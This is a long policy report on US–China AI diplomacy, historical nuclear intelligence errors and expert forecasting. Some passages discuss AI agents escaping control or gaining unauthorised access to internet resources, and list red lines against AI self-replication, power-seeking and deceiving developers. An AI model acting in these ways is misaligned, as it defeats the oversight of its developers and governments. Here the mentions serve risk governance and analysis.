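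The specialists disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's threshold, the two governments would talk early and often, and each would learn a lot about the other's failures. Chan's threshold would protect more secrets, but a break-in that had not yet harmed anyone might go unreported, even though such a break-in looks like spying.

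Triolo suggests that technical staff could work in the existing safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. China's institute, CnAISDA, apparently began without its own staff and would have to change a great deal before it could answer an urgent call. The government receiving the call must also be willing to take it. When the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister and said Beijing had declined.

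Triolo thinks the channel could be useful in tense periods, but only if it protects sensitive information. To calm the other side, a government mainly needs to say which systems its AI agents have entered, whether anyone has stopped them and whom to call. It doesn't need to name the model or explain how the agents got in, although a victim trying to repair its network would want that explanation too.

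Trust is a harder problem. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI, but a government that had attacked on purpose could use the channel to claim that its AI agents had escaped, and the victim could not easily check. The Americans would need a history of reporting small incidents honestly before Beijing believed them about a large one, which is an argument for Triolo's lower threshold.

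The September texts do not settle any of this. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end.

### Talks without a slowdown

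Neither government has offered to slow AI development. Trump rejects regulation that might "stifle" the technology, and The Free Press Journal reported that Chinese leaders had turned down the calls from Anthropic and OpenAI for a slowdown. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

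Talks continued after the new chip limits of 16 November. CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reports that Asia-Pacific officials announced a consensus on AI issues the next day, and Trump and Xi met two days after that. The two countries can therefore discuss accidents while competing hard over chips.

The two countries have not shown that they can agree to anything that would slow their AI development. Warning a rival about a runaway agent does not restrict either country's AI programme, and promising to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons restricts it very little. A limit on training, or a rule that delayed a model's release until it had passed a test, would be much more demanding. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks that September's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries will allow.

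Chan thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident that America is ahead. McGuire says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. Both may be right, since a country that feels safely ahead has less to lose by talking, while one that is catching up has a reason not to accept limits. If Trump came to believe that China had caught up, he might lose interest in talks too.

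### Scientists and other unofficial talks

Track-two dialogues are talks between experts of two countries who do not formally represent their governments. The best-known one on catastrophic risk is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Its organisers include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, and Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan and Fu Ying have also taken part. The participants agreed on a text at each of their first four meetings:

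- Ditchley Park, England, October 2023: They asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.
- Beijing, March 2024: They proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself or deceive its developers.
- Venice, September 2024: They asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to make developers show that their systems would not cross the red lines.
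- Shanghai, July 2025: They asked for red lines that outsiders could verify, and for more research on systems that are safe by design.

These texts are far more demanding than anything Trump and Xi have agreed to, partly because the signatories do not have to carry them out. Neither government has adopted the red lines.

The dialogues may have had some influence on official texts. The scientists in Venice recommended "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. Five months later the same phrase appeared in CnAISDA's launch statement, though only in English. Yao and Fu belong to both groups, so the phrase may well have come from the dialogues. But CnAISDA cannot make rules. In April 2025 the Politburo called for early warning and emergency response, which also resembles the Venice text. This is weak evidence of influence, because Chinese officials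 use similar language when planning for many other kinds of emergency.

Roytburg also suggests that Xi echoed Bengio. Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI must demonstrably remain "under our control", and Xi used almost the same words at the White House the next day. However, a committee of China's science ministry had already demanded human control of AI in 2021, so Xi did not need to get the idea from Bengio.

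Other unofficial talks have focused on military AI or included companies. Brookings and Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua University have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and its participants worked on shared definitions of technical terms. The governments now need such a definition for the word "incident". The dialogue also covered the risks of AI in nuclear command years before Biden and Xi met in Lima. It may have helped lead to their statement, though American officials had their own reasons to want one. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva the year before, and that the governments knew about it. Those meetings do not seem to have led to a public commitment by either government.

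Even when such talks have an effect, it is hard to trace. An official who picks up an idea at a private meeting has little reason to say where it came from, and a Chinese official may have good reasons not to. The clearest result so far is that scientists in the two countries know each other and have agreed on which risks to worry about.

### Whether talks leak technology or buy time

Opponents of safety talks worry that China would use them to improve its own AI. RAND takes the worry seriously, because many safety techniques also make a system more capable. Training a model on human ratings can make it more polite, but also more faithful to Communist Party ideology. A test of how well a model hacks can be used to train models to hack better. Research on what happens inside models has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

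Better safety could also encourage China to use AI more boldly. American officials had a similar fear about Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The United States had given the Soviet Union the technology for electronic locks that prevent unauthorised launches, but refused to give it to Pakistan, partly because safer weapons might have led Pakistan to keep more of them ready to fire.

One answer is that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND accepts this but thinks a delay of a few months could still matter if AI begins to progress much faster. It recommends choosing subjects for talks carefully. Officials can discuss how to manage risks, where to draw red lines, how to report incidents and how to run a safety institute without revealing the most sensitive technical knowledge. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, because China has more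 experience of requiring it.

The incident channel fits that advice fairly well. Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing models is riskier, because if the Americans share the hacking tests themselves, they may give China the training material RAND warns about. They could explain when they test a model and who may stop its release without revealing much that would help China build a better one.

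The other worry is that China talks to gain time. Looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September, and in November an economist quoted by The Straits Times said that China needed to stop the "spiral" of new restrictions. Beijing therefore has a motive to keep Trump friendly. But the talks did not prevent the November chip limits. There would be more reason to worry if the United States started delaying controls to protect the dialogue.

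Other countries suspect the Americans of something similar. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned against using safety as a reason to deny others technology.

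## Historical cases: rivals misjudged and scientists who advised

It is too early to know which American beliefs about Chinese AI are wrong. The nuclear rivalries of the last century are easier to judge because many secret estimates are now public and historians know much more about what the other side was doing.

### The race against a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin split uranium in 1938. European physicists such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi were extremely worried that Germany would build an atomic bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* of August 1939, Einstein (1939) told President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. These facts suggested an interest in uranium but didn't show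 that anyone was building a bomb.

By June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, feared that Germany was a year ahead. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, he wrote, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had seen no intelligence on the German programme. He reasonably assumed that German scientists were as good as his own, but he was wrong to assume that their government would make the same choice as his. The German government judged a bomb too difficult to finish during the war and kept only a small research programme, in the same months that the US government moved from research to production.

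British intelligence had worked out by the end of 1943 that Germany was not building an atomic bomb. It could follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would need. A British spy may even have reported Germany's 1942 decision not to try to build one, though *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects for an Atomic Bomb?* acknowledges that the evidence for this is thin. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he would not treat the matter as settled while any report suggested otherwise. That November the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who followed the Allied armies into Europe with a team of investigators, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near having one.

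Goudsmit was right about the programme but less reliable about the people in it. *Oversimplifications* (2024), a chapter in a history of the German project, describes how some documents and his own prejudices misled him into thinking that Heisenberg had not understood how a bomb would work. The Germans also misjudged their rivals. Time reported that Goudsmit told a Senate hearing they had thought the Allies were even further from a bomb than Germany was.

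The American project went on regardless. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had left the project's laboratory at Los Alamos in December 1944. He saw no reason to stay once it became clear that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

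He later asked others who had also joined out of fear of Germany why they had stayed. Most often they told him they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

Rotblat wrote this 40 years later, and *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) calls the real circumstances of his departure "far more complicated". Security officers had accused him of planning to spy for the Soviets. They then conceded that the charge was worthless, and he agreed to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. But according to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds when the German threat disappeared.

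Fear of a rival can start a project that continues after the fear is gone. By 1944, the war with Japan and a possible conflict with the Soviet Union gave the United States other reasons to continue the Manhattan Project, and thousands of people wanted to see the result. A similar project for AGI would probably be hard to stop even if China turned out not to be racing.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched Sputnik, the first satellite, a few weeks later. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

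The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief. In February 1959 he claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA, reports that the agency's analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. When his son asked why he was exaggerating, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than making Americans believe in Soviet power.

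In February 1960 the agencies issued new estimates of how many launchers the Soviets would have. Parkinson and Potter compare these with the later count:

| Date | Actual launchers | Estimate by most agencies | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Air Force accepted that the Soviets were not running a crash programme. Its figures for later years were higher because its intelligence chief insisted that the Soviets wanted decisive superiority and would not settle for deterring an attack. The other agencies thought superiority would cost Moscow too much.

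Analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but hardly any about deployed missiles. By April 1960 a committee had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed no operational ones outside the test range. After asking American contractors what it took to deploy missiles, CIA officers calculated that a force of 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers. It was hard to see how spies and spy planes could have missed work on that scale, but the Air Force concluded that they had. The CIA was baffled but, like Groves with the German bomb, refused to treat missing evidence as proof that there were no missiles. In August 1960 the CIA's director still expected 400 launchers by mid-1963.

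New sources settled the question within about a year. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union that same month. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. Even so, most agencies estimated in June that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers, while the Army and Navy said "a few". By September the estimate had fallen to 10 to 25, which was still too high.

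The first Soviet ICBM was a good rocket but an impractical weapon, because it needed enormous support facilities and a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The CIA later concluded that Moscow had decided some time in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model, a decision the analysts had missed.

That better missile exploded on the launch pad in October 1960 during preparations for its first test, killing Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, and many engineers. According to later Russian accounts, haste was to blame, because Nedelin kept people working around the fuelled rocket rather than lose time by draining it. The accident is some evidence that rivalry leads to carelessness, but competition with America was only one source of the pressure. Another was the wish to launch before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution.

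In the United States, the people who spread high estimates of Soviet missile numbers often gained from them. As the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out, the estimates helped the Air Force argue for its own missiles and helped Democrats attack President Eisenhower. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that nobody told him the truth until he took office. A paper that the Arms Control Association quotes concludes that Kennedy "chose to believe the Air Force numbers". But the CIA's numbers were also far too high, so he would have seen a gap even if he had believed those instead.

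In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to speed up production of missiles and missile submarines, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. Eisenhower had already planned to build hundreds, so the missile gap cannot explain all of them. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes a tape on which Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later told him that the gap was a myth that "did great harm". Some of that harm may have come from the Soviet response. Penkovsky had warned that the Soviets would have many missiles in the end, and by about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States. They might have built them anyway, but the large American build-up gave them another reason.

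### Team B

Fifteen years later, conservatives accused the CIA of the opposite mistake, underestimating the Soviet Union, and a board of presidential advisers asked for a second opinion. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outsiders see the same secret evidence as his analysts and write competing reports. Two of the outside teams studied the technical subjects of Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. A third, later famous as Team B, studied what the Soviet leaders wanted.

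Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired the team. Its members included Paul Nitze, who had served in several administrations, and a retired general who had run the Pentagon's intelligence agency. The organisers picked people who already took a more pessimistic view of the Soviet threat than the CIA did, as the team acknowledged in its report.

Team B argued that CIA analysts focused too much on counting weapons and not enough on Soviet purposes. It also accused them of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It concluded from Soviet military writing and Russian history that Moscow was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

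The team decided what the Soviets wanted, then interpreted weak evidence to fit. It found no sign of a Soviet system for tracking submarines without using sound, but it assumed the Soviets must have wanted one and suggested they might already have deployed it. It also expected them to have about 500 new Backfire bombers by early 1984. The real number was 235, according to the political scientist Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a critical history of the exercise.

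Newspapers were reporting on Team B by December 1976, and several of its members went on to campaign against arms control and serve under President Reagan. It is uncertain how much Team B contributed to the military build-up of those years, because many Americans distrusted Moscow for other reasons, above all the invasion of Afghanistan. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the exercise in 1978 for representing only one side of the argument. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its own forecasts since 1974 and found that it had overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces. Team B had pushed the agency further towards this error.

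Pipes never accepted this verdict, and he had a point about mirror-imaging. Warsaw Pact war plans that became public after 1989 show that Soviet commanders took fighting with nuclear weapons very seriously. But preparing for such a war doesn't mean they wanted one. John Hines and colleagues, who interviewed former Soviet officers and officials for the Pentagon in the early 1990s, concluded that Americans had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness.

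### Scientists at Geneva and Pugwash

In the summer of 1958, scientists from four Western and four Communist countries met in Geneva to determine whether anyone could detect secret nuclear tests. Western governments feared that the Soviets would cheat on a ban. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories led the American team, and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet one.

After seven weeks, they agreed that 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships could police a ban on explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The next day Eisenhower offered to suspend tests and negotiate a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn and did not start again until 1961.

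The scientists had very little evidence about underground explosions, most of it from a single American test in 1957. New tests in Nevada in October 1958 produced weaker signals than they had expected, so more explosions could pass for small earthquakes. Physicists at RAND then calculated that a country could muffle a blast by setting it off in a large cavern. When the Americans asked to reopen the technical findings in January 1959, the Soviets suspected bad faith. Negotiators spent the next four years arguing about how many inspections each country would have to allow. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests.

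The Geneva experts made a mistake, but new measurements exposed it within months. The experts also got their governments to negotiate by turning a vague fear of cheating into a quantitative problem. They could not settle how many inspections would be enough, because that depended partly on how much cheating a government was willing to risk, which was for politicians to decide.

The Pugwash conferences, the best-known forerunner of today's dialogues between American and Chinese AI scientists, were less official. The first brought together 22 scientists from ten countries in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957. Rotblat spent much of his later life on the conferences and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash organisation.

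In an influential 1992 article, *The Emergence of Cooperation*, Emanuel Adler argued that such experts changed policy. He calls them an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who agree about what causes what and can get governments to listen. Around 1960, American strategists and scientists developed the idea that two enemies could both be safer if they limited some weapons together. Missile defences were an example, because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's. Some of these thinkers joined the Kennedy administration, and they and their colleagues explained the idea to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences and elsewhere. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

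Matthew Evangelista's 1999 book *Unarmed Forces* uses Soviet archives and interviews to look more closely at Moscow. In one of its cases, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, and the next year his scientific adviser Yevgeny Velikhov helped a private American group set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, a kind of access Soviet officials had refused for decades. Evangelista also explains why contacts could influence policy for years and then seem to have no effect. Outsiders find it hard to reach the leaders of a centralised state, but a leader they persuade can act quickly. In the United States, outsiders can get a hearing more easily but find it harder to change policy.

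There is also some direct evidence of scientists' influence. In 1962, scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations as a substitute for some inspections. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December, but the proposal did not produce a ban on underground tests.

Sceptics can explain the same events without crediting the scientists. In 1967, after several years of such conversations, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin still told President Johnson that defensive weapons were harmless. Moscow agreed to limits only after the United States began building its own defences, which might have been better than Soviet ones. Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race before Velikhov's American friends arrived. Leaders may listen to experts who recommend what they already want to do. Even *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), Times Higher Education's admiring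 review of Rotblat's biography, says "it usually ends in tears" when scientists try to play international politics.

The scientists plausibly gave leaders who wanted a treaty a workable design, and gave Soviet reformers arguments they could use at home, though they probably did not create the wish for a treaty. Both kinds of help are useful, but they depend on a leader who is at least open to an agreement.

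### Which outsiders helped

In August 1959 the CIA's director called in the Hyland panel, a group of missile engineers and officers from industry and all three services. Based on earlier results, the panel had expected 20 to 30 Soviet ICBM tests since its last meeting, but there had been only 15. It concluded that the Soviets were working at a "deliberate" pace rather than in a crash programme, and most of the intelligence agencies soon adopted this correction.

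Several members worked on American missiles and stood to gain if the Soviet programme looked frightening, but they revised their view downwards because they had made a prediction that evidence could contradict. Team B's account of Soviet aims was much harder to contradict, because any weapon the Soviets built counted as a sign of ambition, and if nobody could find a weapon, the Soviets might be hiding it.

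Outsiders advising on technical questions may also need to consider intentions. The Hyland panel also predicted that the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962, several times the real number. To make that forecast, the engineers had to guess what Moscow had decided. An estimate that ignores intentions can also mislead. Early in the missile gap, analysts reported how many missiles the Soviets could build, and readers took this as a forecast of how many they would build. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the new figures were estimates of what Moscow probably would do. Some senators suspected a trick, but those figures were closer to the truth.

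A guess about a decision is more reliable when the decision would leave traces. A country that had decided to deploy 500 missiles would need construction workers, railways and launch sites, whereas an aim such as world domination is compatible with almost any number of missiles. It was therefore useful for CIA officers to calculate the number of construction workers, and they needed American engineers to do it.

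Rotblat did something similar in the 1950s, without inside information. A Japanese scientist told him what was in the radioactive dust that an American hydrogen bomb had dropped on a fishing boat. From this he deduced how the bomb worked and that it was far more powerful than he had told the public. An AI specialist could likewise work out how many chips and how much electricity a Chinese superintelligence project would need, and what else would have to be happening if one existed.

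Training on the rival country did not keep Team B from misjudging it. Pipes knew far more about Russia than the Hyland engineers did, but he led a group chosen for its conclusions. Who picks the experts may matter as much as what they know. A panel on Chinese AI would have the same weakness if it included only people who expect a race to superintelligence, even if they all spoke Chinese.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

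Governments ran every programme in these cases. Groves could have recommended stopping the atomic bomb project, and Roosevelt could have stopped it. No American official has that kind of authority over several competing AI companies, and a researcher who resigns from one can work for another the next week. A history of government estimates therefore leaves out much of what drives AI, though it may help explain the technology industry's lobbying. The Air Force of 1960 had privileged information and something to gain, and it exaggerated a foreign threat. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's warnings about China with past cases of this kind.

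Stopping frontier AI training would also mean giving up products that millions of people use, whereas countries that stopped nuclear tests gave up very little commercially. An inspector could not easily tell civilian training from military training, because the same run may serve both. Uranium has civilian uses too, but a power station needs fuel that is much less enriched than a bomb's, and nobody has found an equally clear line for AI.

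The most important difference is in what outsiders can measure. Satellites could photograph launch sites, and a few more passes were enough to settle the argument. Satellite photographs can also show a data centre, but not what the models inside can do. Both sides could measure Geneva's limit of five kilotons. There is no such unit for how dangerous a model is, and better methods can change what the same chips produce. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run such improvements will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, in which case counting data centres would not be enough to detect it.

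AI is easier to judge in one respect. Rendall and colleagues note that it does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. For now, anyone can download and test many of China's best models, whereas American engineers in 1960 could not test a Soviet missile. That would change if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best work, and testing published models does not reveal what the companies are keeping back.

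## Studies of expert forecasts and of errors about China

Team B was a single panel whose organisers chose its members for their views, so its mistakes are weak evidence about specialists in general. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a much larger test. For almost 20 years, he asked people who gave political and economic advice for a living to forecast events, then compared their forecasts with what happened.

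### Tetlock's experts

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the study included 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions. The Journal of Accountancy puts the number of predictions at 82,361. Both figures probably describe the same data, because each expert divided the probability among three possible outcomes, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,000.

A typical question was whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain strength at the next election. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins explains that Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. Experts are well calibrated if events they thought 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. Discrimination rewards high probabilities for things that happen and low ones for things that don't. A forecaster who always hedges can be well calibrated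 but not very useful.

The results were humbling:

- The experts, who typically had a doctorate and 12 years in their field, barely beat a rule that gave each outcome a one in three chance.
- They were no more accurate inside their own field than outside it, though they were more confident.
- Simple rules, such as assuming that the recent past would continue, beat them.
- Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts.

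People who retell this finding usually leave out the undergraduates. The outsiders who matched the specialists were mostly experts in other fields. *The Limits of Expertise*, from The Scholar's Stage, quotes a passage in which Tetlock saw no reason to think area specialists were better than "attentive readers of the New York Times" at interpreting new situations. So an economist who follows China in the newspapers might forecast Chinese politics about as well as someone who has studied it for decades, but a person who knows nothing about China should not expect to.

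In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock left out questions the experts would have found too easy, which are the ones on which a field agrees. Every China specialist, for example, knows that the national legislature does not vote down the leadership's five-year plans, so nobody would ask them about it. An AI researcher who had never thought about it might give the wrong answer. Tetlock's study therefore measures how well experts do on questions they find hard, and misses much of what they know that others don't.

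How the experts thought mattered more to their accuracy than what they had studied. Tetlock called those who explained everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who combined many small ideas foxes. The foxes were more accurate, partly because they changed their minds more. When events surprised them, foxes revised their estimates by about 59 percent as much as the rules of probability required, while hedgehogs revised theirs by 19 percent. Whatever their training, people who are certain that China is or isn't racing for superintelligence have reason to worry about this result.

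Foxes did worse than experts overall when a question was split into many detailed scenarios. When Tetlock did this with the question of whether Canada would break up, the experts' probabilities added up to 158 percent on average, and the foxes' to 209 percent. Each scenario seemed plausible by itself. The AI race also produces many vivid scenarios, and anyone who reads enough may end up believing more of them than can all be true.

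### Tournaments, and the claim about secret intelligence

Tetlock's experts were anonymous and had nothing to win, so they may not have tried very hard. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting competition from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes five teams and a control group that answered hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013.

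IARPA used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The lowest average score wins, and confident mistakes raise the average sharply. A forecaster who says 80 percent, for example, scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won easily. Its best method beat the simple average of the control group by 60 percent. Training people to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10 percent, and so did working in teams or markets. Better ways of combining forecasts added another 35 percent. The formula gives more weight to people with good records and then pushes the result away from 50 percent, because if several people with different evidence each say 70 percent, their combined evidence usually justifies a higher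 figure.

The project also put the top 2 percent of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. They were just as accurate the following year, so their success was not simply luck. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said the project had changed how he saw his older results, because it showed that organisers could find and develop forecasting talent.

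The tournament's most famous claim, that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret reports by about 30 percent, is not well supported, so it is not a strong reason to ask generalists about China and ignore specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Yagudin and Arb, 2022) re-examines the comparison behind the claim, by Goldstein and others. The winning forecasts came from a formula that combined the forecasts of thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. The researchers chose that formula after seeing the results, though several others did almost as well. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal betting market with few traders. When the public forecasters also used a market, the two groups did about equally well, and a simple average of the public forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

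The gap depended heavily on how each side combined its forecasts. A commenter on the review added that nobody knows whether the analysts were betting on their own subjects. A specialist on the Horn of Africa, for example, may have been casually guessing the price of the rouble. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether generalists or specialists forecast better. Technicalities and colleagues found surprisingly few studies that test this properly. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally.

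A 2022 tournament allows a more direct comparison of specialists with other forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists answering within their own field were almost equally accurate, and members of the public were far less accurate than either. Neither the superforecasters nor the specialists beat a rule that extended the current trend.

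On AI, the specialists seemed to do better than the superforecasters. Across four benchmarks, they gave an average probability of 24.6 percent to the results that occurred, while the superforecasters gave 9.7 percent. The specialists may have done better because they knew the subject, or simply because they expected their own field to move fast and it did. Specialists also expected more progress than superforecasters did in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, but progress in both was slower than either group expected. People who know AI can probably correct outsiders who underestimate it, but their expectation of fast progress may also lead them to overestimate how quickly a Chinese laboratory can catch up.

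### Forecasts about China in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters have answered a few precise questions about Chinese AI. One, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model*, was whether a Chinese model would reach the top three of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. DeepSeek's R1 reached the top three on 23 January 2025.

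That March, 32 forecasters together gave a 65 percent chance that a Chinese model would finish the month ahead of every Anthropic model on the same leaderboard, and one did (Metaculus, *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all Anthropic*, 2025). The forecast that a Chinese model would finish ahead of every Google model was 25 percent, and none did (Metaculus, *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all Google*, 2025). The Brier scores are 0.12 and 0.06, both better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. But the forecasters answered on 12 March, when they could already see the leaderboard, so they mainly had to judge whether it would change in under three weeks. China specialists and other forecasters do not seem to have been scored publicly on the same questions about Chinese AI.

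The only expert forecasts of relations between the two countries are surveys, which are hard to score for accuracy. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) polled 79 former American officials and China experts in December 2025, most of whom had more than 20 years of experience and good Mandarin. About a third expected relations to become more cooperative in 2026, a third expected more antagonism, and a third expected little change. They were also divided about the past year, with 26 percent saying relations were more stable than a year earlier and 57 percent disagreeing.

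A larger and less specialised group was more pessimistic. MERICS's *China Forecast 2026 Survey Results* (2025) reports the views of 766 experts and observers, about four in five of them European. Sixty-one percent expected political ties between China and the United States to deteriorate, and 12 percent expected them to improve.

By early December 2026, Trump and Xi had met three times that year, agreed on a channel for AI incidents and kept their trade truce. That looks closer to what the optimistic third of the Americans forecast than to the majority view in the MERICS poll. It doesn't show that the Americans had more expertise, though, because another third of them predicted the opposite. Timing may also explain why the two groups differed, since MERICS began its poll in October, during the fight over rare earths, and the Americans answered after Trump and Xi had agreed to the truce in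 South Korea.

Forecasts about technology are harder to judge. Nearly three-quarters of the MERICS respondents expected relations in that area to worsen. Washington then loosened its chip controls in January and tightened them in November. Neither survey defined what would count as better or worse, so both optimists and pessimists can claim they were right. Tetlock and colleagues criticize this kind of prediction because, when it seems to fail, the forecaster can always answer that the event nearly happened or will happen later.

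*Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (China Focus, 2026) reports that the most popular reason among Chinese respondents for expecting a trade agreement, chosen by 45 percent, was that both sides would find high tariffs too costly. That is a good explanation of the truce, and it doesn't take specialist training to think of it.

Almost 80 percent of the MERICS respondents expected "major" or "very major" progress in Chinese AI in 2026. They were probably right, but China can make major progress without gaining on the United States. Stanford's annual AI report, quoted by Futurism, put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, after a year in which the gap had widened and narrowed. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* tracks a more specific forecast, which is easier to prove wrong, that a Chinese laboratory will take first place on a major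 leaderboard. Chinese models had reached the top five, but the page still listed first place as an open question.

### What China researchers warn against

Many mistakes about China concern present facts, so better forecasting would not necessarily prevent them. Several young researchers interviewed fifteen China scholars about how such mistakes happen. Twelve worked at universities and three at think tanks, nearly all in the Netherlands, Denmark and Britain, with one in the United States. The interviewers had little training in interviewing, found most of the scholars through people they knew, and quoted whatever they found interesting. The results can't show how common any mistake is, so they are best treated as a list of warnings from experienced people.

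Many of the scholars warned against writing as if Xi personally decided everything. The party has more than 90 million members, and one person can't make all its decisions. Several also disliked the pressure to portray China as good or bad. One said that readers call a scholar an apologist for describing anything that isn't terrible, and another said that an editor had demanded harsher criticism than the evidence justified. Judging China good or bad does little to help a reader learn whether Chinese laboratories test their models.

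Another complaint was about students who explain modern behaviour by quoting ancient philosophy, writing that Confucianism teaches something and the Chinese therefore do it. The scholar who raised this wanted "actual data" instead. The argument that China will accept AI safety rules because its culture values harmony has the same flaw. The same reasoning could just as easily support the claim that Chinese engineers never question their bosses.

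Other outsiders make the reverse mistake and expect China to follow Europe's path, in which wealth led to interest groups and then to competing parties. The scholars disagreed about how far ordinary theories apply to China. One said that using a theory built around election campaigns to study Chinese politics was like eating soup with a fork. Another thought that if a standard method fails in China, the method must be flawed.

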